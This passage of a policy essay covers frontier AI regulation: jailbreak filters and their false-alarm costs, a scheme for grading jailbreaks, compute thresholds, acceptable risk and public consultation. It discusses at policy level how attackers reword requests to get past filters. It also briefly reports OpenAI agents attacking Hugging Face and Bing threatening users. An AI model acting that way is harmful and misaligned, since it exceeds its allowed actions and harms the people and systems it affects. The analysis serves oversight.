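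A government that requires a new filter should also compare it with the old one. If the old filter stopped 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, the new one stops four more attacks and adds about 100,000 false alarms, or 25,000 for each extra attack stopped. The case for requiring the new filter is then much weaker, even though it still stops 99% of the attacks.

The filter could still be worth using. If each false alarm costs the user ten cents of annoyance, the filter costs about $20,000 a day and breaks even if each attack it stops would have done about $200 of damage. If each false alarm costs a programmer $5 of working time, the filter costs about $1 million a day and each attack would have to do about $10,000 of damage. An attack that shuts down a hospital does far more damage than that. But the filter prevents almost no damage if attackers can simply take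 their requests to another model.

An attacker can also reword a request and try again. If each new version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 versions would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a developer can suspend an account after the first few. Account monitoring is therefore an important part of the safeguard, and the catch rate for single requests does not measure it.

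Some outside testers now measure how often models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both. A government could ask for these two error rates before it requires a filter.

### Four criteria for grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government argued over whether the Amazon finding was serious without any agreed way to measure seriousness. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

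1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same, and low on the second because it was narrow. The account lacks the detail needed to score the others. An official who accepted these criteria could still have disagreed with Anthropic about the scores, but both would have known which fact they disagreed about.

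The baseline for the first criterion moves over time. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given an attacker a great advantage, but finding it now adds nothing because ordinary scanners can do so too. A moving baseline is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, but over time it could hide a growing danger. If every developer's model gets slightly better at hacking each month, no jailbreak goes far beyond what competing models offer, so each one scores low even as attackers as a whole become much stronger. A government would need to track the baseline itself as well as how far each jailbreak exceeds it.

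In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale security teams use to rank software flaws. A shared scale would let a ministry and a company compare findings quickly, but the ministry would still have to decide what score requires action. The companies that write the scale would also be subject to any rule that used it, so an agency that adopted it should check the scores itself.

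### How much evidence before acting

Governments will rarely have all the evidence they want. Bommasani and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless, while one that waits may be unprepared for a sudden jump in capability.

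Newsom leaned towards waiting when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that policy must rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, took a related position that year in the article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, writing that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went further and wanted no new regulation until people understand AI's marginal risks.

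Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from appearing. Developers hold most of the information and choose what to release. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them depend on the industry for money or jobs. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. They compare the demand for more proof with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, when a doctor told Congress to do nothing about smoking without reasonably positive evidence.

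The comparison shows that such demands can be a delaying tactic, but not that this one was. An undisclosed interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but the argument may still be sound. Casper and colleagues' distinction between two types of rule is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a rule on nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because rules on registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures.

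One objection is that these measures burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the burden is usually much lighter than a ban's, and that large developers have already promised to do much of the work. Another objection is that a reporting duty will lead to a ban later. They reply that this would happen only if legislators concluded from the reports that a ban was needed, and that legislators should act on such evidence. Their case is convincing for a duty to keep and share records, but less so for a process rule that delays a product, such as a long review before release, because the delay can cost a company as much as some bans would.

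The California report brought the two sides closer together. Its lead writers and advisers include several of the seventeen researchers, yet it accepts simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical predictions as evidence rather than asking governments to wait for observed harm. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It also recommends several things that Casper and colleagues want, including outside evaluations and the reporting of harmful incidents. The remaining disagreement is mostly about strict measures and how much proof they require.

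The June order was one of those strict measures because it took a product away from its users, so both sides would expect more evidence for it than for a duty to report jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues might add that officials would have had better evidence if the law had already required developers to produce it.

### Who has to prove what

In American law, who bears the burden of proof depends on the product. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency long had to prove the danger. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

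Neither arrangement suits frontier models well. No developer can prove that its model has no undiscovered jailbreak, so the rule for drugs, taken literally, would keep every model off the market. The old rule for chemicals would leave the burden of proof with an agency that lacks the model, the usage logs and often the staff. It makes more sense for each side to prove what it is best able to. The developer could be required to show before release how its safeguards performed in agreed tests, including how often they blocked harmless requests. An agency that wanted further safeguards would then have to identify what the tests had missed and explain why those safeguards would help.

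Developers should be required to record such evidence, because otherwise they have a reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against documenting dangers, since the documents can be used against them in court. By that reasoning, a company that investigates a weakness is worse off than one that never looks for it.

An emergency justifies acting on less proof, but only for a while. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. After that, whoever wants the restriction to continue has to justify it with evidence. The June order had no expiry date and lasted 18 days.

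An agency must also explain its decisions when the evidence is uncertain. In the airbag case, the government cited "substantial uncertainty" about whether people would use the automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held that an agency must still explain the evidence it has and connect that evidence to its choice.

An agency could do this for a frontier model without publishing anything that helps an attacker. It could say which kind of ability worried it, whether other models had the same ability, how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. It could give the false-alarm rate, the test dates and the versions of the model and filter. It could also say who did the testing, how much access they had and whether any of them disagreed with the conclusion. It would leave out the prompts, any unpatched software flaws and anything from secret intelligence, and say that it had done so.

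A record like this would also help catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside experts can catch the NSA's errors, because the agency both helps set the classified standard and applies it. Published figures would let other laboratories check whether they got similar results on models they could test.

There is plenty of precedent for describing security findings publicly. Anthropic's 2025 post told the public what kinds of attack the government testers had used, without giving the prompts. CAISI had published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, describes a letter in which Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited that research and asked the White House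 to let the center publish again "to the extent possible". He sent it on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. By then Anthropic had built a filter against the Amazon technique, so officials could have described what they had found with little risk of helping anyone repeat it.

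## Thresholds and who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if the government had published its full test results for Fable 5's new filter, they would not have shown whether the remaining failures were tolerable. That depends on how much people gain from the model and how much risk they will accept in return.

People arguing about AI rules often confuse the decision about how much risk is acceptable with the decision about which models a rule covers. Dam safety shows the difference. A state has to decide which dams its inspectors visit, perhaps every dam over 25 feet high, and how rare a flood each of those dams must withstand. Engineers can judge whether the 25-foot threshold covers the dangerous dams, and they can estimate the chance that a dam will fail in a once-in-1,000-years flood. But they have no special authority to tell the families downstream to accept that chance.

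Most frontier AI laws set a precise threshold for which models they cover, but they don't specify the level of acceptable risk those models must meet.

### Computing power, capability and revenue

Legislators have mostly set thresholds by computing power, counted as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable, though the count does not measure danger. A developer can also work out the total before training starts, so it knows early which rules will apply.

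The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations began as a stopgap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in US bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order, where the figure was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined something better. President Trump rescinded the order before the department finished, and the states kept the figure.

A threshold based on measured capability is closer to what people fear, but officials can apply it only once there is a model to test, and they also have to choose the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many tests into a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. A legislature could set a threshold on such a scale, but a general score could miss a model that is very good at virology but mediocre at most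 other things.

A company's revenue does not measure how dangerous its AI models are. California's legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. They later raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, as the California State Assembly (2025) recorded in September. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing therefore has lighter duties than an established company with the same model.

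| Rule | What brings a model or developer under it | Who set it | Who can change it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | European Parliament and Council | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The figure, and a list of models that the Commission must publish |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | State legislature | State legislature | The figures, but no official list of models |
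| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same figures as California | State legislature | State legislature, with details left to a new state office | The figures |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations, and further tests of how advanced and risky the system is | The cabinet, by decree | The cabinet | The decree |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | US security agencies | The same agencies | Nothing, unless a developer or official announces it |

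The EU has the most flexible of the published arrangements. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include its test results and number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period.

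California's legislators delegated less power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that provision. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited anyone to comment until 1 June 2026. This process is slow, but the public can follow every step, and elected representatives make the final decision.

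The classified US threshold can cover a model as soon as a test shows a worrying ability, however little computing power went into it. But outsiders cannot tell what the threshold is or whether it has changed. The Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. The order has at least one such gap, because it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen.

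### Leading models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which get more out of each operation.

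A hypothetical model has leading capabilities and was trained using 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer earns billions of dollars a year and has trained at least one larger model.

In the EU, the model is covered automatically because its training compute is four times the threshold. If better algorithms had let the developer stop at 8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which is below the threshold, the Commission could still designate it.

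California's law covers the developer, because its larger model makes it a "frontier developer", but mostly doesn't cover this model. The developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, but a model below the threshold doesn't count as one. The developer's safety framework also has to cover only its frontier models. New York's law will work the same way. South Korea's safety duties would not apply at all, and when the Korean law took effect in January 2026, officials knew of no model that met its standard.

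The US cyber review could cover the model if it was good enough at hacking.

Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, so Californians have not lost much information yet. But the state cannot fine a developer for dropping a report that the law never required. The disclosure also covers only "most" models. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Fable and Mythos may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has not published a total for each model, so outsiders cannot tell which ones did.

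Nesov's own estimates show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a model meets the threshold. He had put some of Anthropic's Opus models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have made them frontier models under California law. After the disclosure, he thought several were probably below the threshold. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, which they currently cannot do.

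The same model can have different computing-power totals under different laws. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, but does not mention computing power used to generate training data.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, though researchers dispute how quickly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate of a threefold gain each year, which shortens the time to about two years. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives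 a 16-fold to 60-fold gain each year, which shortens it to between seven and ten months. The higher estimates measure a different process from the lower ones, namely how quickly other developers catch up with an existing capability, including through training after the main run. They are more relevant to a regulator who wants to know how soon a dangerous capability will be available below the threshold.

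As computing power gets cheaper, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can cover too many ordinary models and miss a few exceptional ones in the same year. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a model that was dangerous in 2026 could fall below a moving threshold by 2028 because somebody had trained a bigger one, even though it was no safer than before.

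In October 2026 David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Kumar and Manning's forecast partly supports him, though one company may own many of the models in it. But Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ would already miss some of the best models on sale. Combining the 10²⁵ threshold with a revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups but still cover Anthropic's own products. To cover the few rich or unusually capable exceptions, a regulator would need a power like the Commission's to designate a model by name, and a duty to publish its reasons.

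Developers are debating a different measure among themselves. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A laboratory would cross a limit only when it could monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but doubted that loss could serve as the basis for a limit. Radar Digital reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss would have treated all three the same, and it would have encouraged developers to put more effort into later training, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine several tests of the finished model and let independent evaluators see its internal work.

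### Who sets the acceptable risk now

None of these thresholds determines how safe a covered model has to be. In the EU, the developer largely decides that, under the Commission's supervision. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not set an acceptable level for the risk that remains. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, gives companies that sign it a procedure for setting that level. A company must define levels of risk for each danger, mostly in terms of what the model can do, explain why it considers a given level acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

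The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office, which can question it and has been backed by the power to impose fines since August 2026. This is a real check, but the AI Office has not published its own acceptable level of risk to compare with the developer's. It could let one company run a chance of disaster that another had judged unacceptable. The public might never find out, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

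California gives developers even more freedom. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 does not "prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. It does define the catastrophic risks they must address as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These figures specify how severe a harm must be to count, but not whether a 1% or 0.01% chance of it is too high.

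New York's legislators came closer with the version of the RAISE Act they passed in 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. They later removed the ban in amendments that aligned the law with California's. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts have applied it to careless drivers and manufacturers for more than a century, and the standard would have let someone other than the developer make the final decision about whether a risk was acceptable.

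Anthropic's draft federal bill also relies on the size of the harm. The government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which reported from a confidential copy that Politico had obtained. Such a law would give most of the power to whoever decides how probable the threat must be before the government acts.

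Legislators also decide how much harm is tolerable when they choose which accidents a company must report. California said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill.

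The federal government set a level of acceptable risk during the June dispute without ever stating it. Officials reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which amounts to accepting no risk. They then settled for a filter that lets some attempts through. Both decisions may have been right, because officials had learned more about the model in between. But another developer cannot tell from these decisions what standard it would have to meet.

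Knowing a model well helps its developer estimate the risk, but gives the developer no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk strangers should bear. The developer also has a large financial interest in the answer. There is still a reasonable argument for letting developers decide, because they know their models best and a number that officials fixed in 2024 would probably look foolish now. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 on similar grounds, as a way to gather evidence while companies design their own risk management and the government checks their claims. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the rest is tolerable.

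California may take the decision about how much risk is acceptable away from companies. In November 2026, the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), set out recommendations under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards, with independent testing during training and after release. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The announcement doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so the state would still have to choose one, and officials could leave it unstated as easily as companies can.

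### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced the same problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its engineers could estimate the chance of a serious accident, but the commission had never decided what chance was acceptable. It published draft safety goals, took comments, tested the goals and adopted a final policy statement in August 1986.

The statement begins with two goals in language anyone can understand. The first is that people living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health because of it. The second is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be no greater than that from other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

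The commission then set numerical limits for these goals. For people close to a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Those other accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. For people in the wider area, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year.

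The commission's staff used the goals to judge whether its rules were strict enough and whether a costly improvement was worth ordering, but the goals did not bind individual plants. Because they are based on deaths among people living nearby, they give little weight to an accident that kills few people but makes a whole region uninhabitable, as the Fukushima disaster did to parts of Japan in 2011. Anyone can criticise this gap because the commission wrote down how much risk it would accept.

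AI regulators could not copy the nuclear numbers. Nuclear engineers build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas a hacker with a jailbroken model deliberately looks for a system's weakest part. The victims also would not be limited to people living within ten miles of a particular site. But the opening sentences did not depend on failure rates. A government could similarly state that a new model should not noticeably raise the risk of a hospital losing its computers to an attack, and then debate how to measure that risk.

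### What a review has to achieve to be worth its cost

Even without a good estimate of the risk, an official can work out how effective a safeguard would have to be. The method is called break-even analysis:

required cut in probability = cost of the safeguard ÷ size of the harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that a review before release delays a model and costs $300 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Officials fear an attack that would do $30 billion of damage. The review pays for itself if it lowers the probability of the attack by at least 300 million ÷ 30 billion, or one percentage point.

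| Damage from the attack | Cut in probability needed to justify a $300 million review |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $30 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $300 billion | 0.1 percentage points |

These are percentage points, not proportions. If the chance of the attack is 2%, a review that halves it gives the one-point reduction needed in the middle case. If the chance is 0.5%, no review can reduce it by a full point. If the damage would be $3 billion, the review cannot be worth its cost unless the attack was at least 10% likely without the review.

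The calculation also shows why it matters who decides. If the attack did $30 billion of damage, the developer might pay only $3 billion of it, because many victims could not prove which model the attacker had used. Suppose the developer also bears the whole cost of the delay. The review is then worthwhile for the developer only if it cuts the probability of the attack by at least ten percentage points, while one point is enough for society as a whole. Even an honest company could therefore refuse a review that the public should want.

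The official's answer depends on three assumptions: the cost of delay, the size of the harm and how much the review reduces its probability. If the government publishes these along with its decision, people with better information can find and correct mistakes. The developer might show that the delay costs $900 million, which raises the required reduction in probability to three percentage points in the middle case. A hospital association might show that the damage estimate leaves out harm to patients. A security researcher might find that attackers can already do the same with three other models, in which case the review would prevent almost no harm.

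These numbers are guesses, and critics may object that publishing them makes them look scientific. But officials who order or decline a review are already guessing whether it does enough good to justify the delay, and leaving out the numbers does not remove that guess. Rough estimates can still be enough to decide. If a review would plausibly cut the probability of a $30 billion harm by two to eight percentage points, it is worthwhile at every value in that range, so officials do not need the exact figure. If the range is 0.2 to 5 points, the calculation does not decide the matter, and officials should say that they relied on their own judgement.

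A stronger version of the objection is that officials can choose the numbers to fit a decision they have already made. If they put the harm at $300 billion, almost any review will seem worth its cost. Publishing the assumptions leaves evidence of this, though it does not prevent it. Officials who used $300 billion to justify delaying one company's model in June would have to explain why they used $3 billion for a competitor's in September.

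American agencies already work this way on terrorism, where the data are equally poor and as much is secret. The White House's long-standing guidance on regulatory analysis recommends break-even calculations when an agency cannot quantify a rule's benefits. The Department of Homeland Security has used them for border and aviation security rules because it could not publish, and probably did not know, the probability of a terrorist attack. Instead, it published how many attacks of a given size a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost, and left readers to judge whether the rule could plausibly prevent that many.

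## Consultation and the influence of the companies being regulated

A hospital association can correct an agency's damage estimate only if it sees the estimate before the decision and somebody at the agency has to consider its reply. Consultation exists to give people that chance. Officials can hold dozens of meetings without providing it, so a meaningful consultation has to meet four conditions:

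1. People have a text to comment on, such as a draft rule, and can see the main evidence behind it.
2. They have enough time to study it and reply before officials decide.
3. People outside the regulated companies can take part, including those who would bear the risk.
4. Officials publish an answer to the main objections, whether or not they accept them.

English courts have applied a similar test since a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Officials must consult while they can still change their plans, give enough information and time for a sensible reply, and consider the replies conscientiously. The fourth condition above is slightly stricter, because outsiders can rarely tell how conscientiously officials considered the replies unless officials explain what they made of them.

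None of this obliges officials to do what commenters want. A company may be right that a rule is unworkable, even if many members of the public disagree.

### Notice and comment

The notice-and-comment procedure in the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 comes close to making the four conditions law. Agencies publish their proposed rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The act sets no minimum period for comments, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. Courts expect an agency to address the important objections when it explains its final rule.

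Courts also expect the agency to show its evidence. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent back an emissions limit for cement plants because the Environmental Protection Agency had disclosed details of its tests too late for the companies to criticise them.

Agencies don't count comments as votes, so the number of comments matters much less than what they contain. One letter pointing out a mistake in an agency's calculations can matter more than millions of other comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign that the broadband industry had funded.

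Agencies may skip the procedure for military and foreign affairs, contracts and grants, and non-binding guidance. They may also skip it for "good cause", such as when a delay would endanger the public. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. They asked for comments afterwards on many of these rules, but in about a third of those cases they never responded to the comments.

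The Trump administration probably had no legal duty to use notice and comment for either of its main actions on frontier models. The June letter to Anthropic was an order to one company, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the procedure, although the provision on emerging technologies has its own notice requirement. For the review framework, the Administrative Procedure Act does not treat the president as an agency, and officials can describe a voluntary arrangement as guidance. The administration was still free to ask for public comments, as the White House did in early 2025 for its planned AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 responses and published them online.

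### The drafting of the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission involved outsiders in drafting its Code of Practice from the start. Nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, publishers, academics and civil liberties groups, took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with how to identify systemic risks, how to reduce them technically and how companies should manage them internally. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio led the group on reducing risks technically.

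The chairs published three drafts. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first, in November 2024, just under four weeks over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third, in March 2025. A company with a policy department can meet these deadlines more easily than a charity with one employee who follows AI. The chairs published no further draft in the four months before the final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the deadline set in the AI Act.

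Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission had a reasonable argument for this, since these companies would have to carry out the Code and knew what was technically feasible. It also promised to share minutes with the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticised the arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), which draws on interviews with participants and on lobbying documents. They said that other participants typed questions into an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer.

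Civil society, rights holders and AI companies all criticised the text. Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because it thought the drafts neglected the threat to reliable news. Rights holders said in July that the final copyright chapter ignored most of their requests. Google had called an earlier draft a step in the wrong direction, and Meta refused to sign the finished Code.

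One change between drafts shows how hard it is to trace influence. The first two drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made this assessment optional, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested. The final Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

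Technology companies had pressed for a narrower list, so the change fits the critics' account. But there is also a legal explanation, because the AI Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The chairs outlined the main changes as they went along, but neither they nor the Commission published the full set of comments with replies. The Code therefore did well on the first condition, less well on time and equal access, and worst on publishing replies to comments, which would have helped outsiders judge between the two explanations.

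### California, from the veto to SB 53

California's legislators weakened SB 1047 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* describes amendments that replaced a proposed state regulator with the Attorney General's office, which could seek civil penalties only after harm had occurred or when public safety was under imminent threat. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* presents this as waffling, though the amendments might explain the change in Anthropic's position. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a trade association for technology companies, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly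 based on risk.

Newsom then asked three prominent academics and policy experts to lead a report on what the state should do instead. They consulted well. Bommasani and colleagues put a draft online in March 2025 with a form for comments and received more than 60 submissions. Universities, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final version, published in June, has a chapter on the main criticisms and what the writers changed. For example, some commenters objected to comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, on the grounds that AI developers publish safety reports voluntarily. The writers kept the comparisons but said they did not mean to equate the companies' motives. After other comments, they strengthened their warning against thresholds based on computing power alone. They did not say who had made which comment, because their form had promised privacy.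 They said they disagreed with many of the criticisms but did not explain why.

State Senator Scott Wiener used the report as the basis for SB 53. His office said in a press release that the bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a wider shift in state bills away from liability and towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047.

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) made the bill stricter by adding annual outside audits, to carry out the experts' recommendation on third-party assessment. The audits would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from the tech industry.

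Two months later, legislators had removed the audits from the bill. The California State Assembly's analysis of 11 September lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Developers would also no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, though they would still send summaries to the state in confidence. The analysis names the trade groups that opposed the bill or wanted changes, and notes that some might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments were printed only late the week before. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the final votes, 59 to 7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29 to 8 in the Senate the next day.

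The public could therefore read the final text for about a week, but the bargaining behind it took place in private. While reporting *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the late changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and other organisations had sent to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permitted but did not require it to withhold them. Wiener's staff did say that he had talked with TechNet, an industry group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

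Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower whistleblower protections. Companies had argued that broad protection could expose their trade secrets, and Gandhi thought this was a fair concern. According to the Assembly's analysis, a covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, so the newspaper goes too far when it says the law does not protect employees who raise the alarm before harm occurs. But the law does cover fewer people than an early draft, which protected contractors and board members. It protects only employees whose job includes dealing with critical safety incidents.

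### What California left to its agencies

SB 53 leaves several decisions to state officials. The Office of Emergency Services designs the incident reporting system, decides how much information to pass on, and publishes an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* adds that the state still has to work out how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how to identify the most serious incidents in the reports. These decisions can matter as much as the September 2025 amendments. For example, the state will learn much less from reports that cover only whether someone was hurt than from reports that explain how the model got past its controls.

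The emergency office may also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of some state duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all allow this if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent. In California, an agency that adopts a regulation must normally give the public at least 45 days to comment and must respond in writing to each objection. This procedure is stricter than the one the legislature followed for the law itself. However, commenters could use it to assess the White House framework only if the framework became public.

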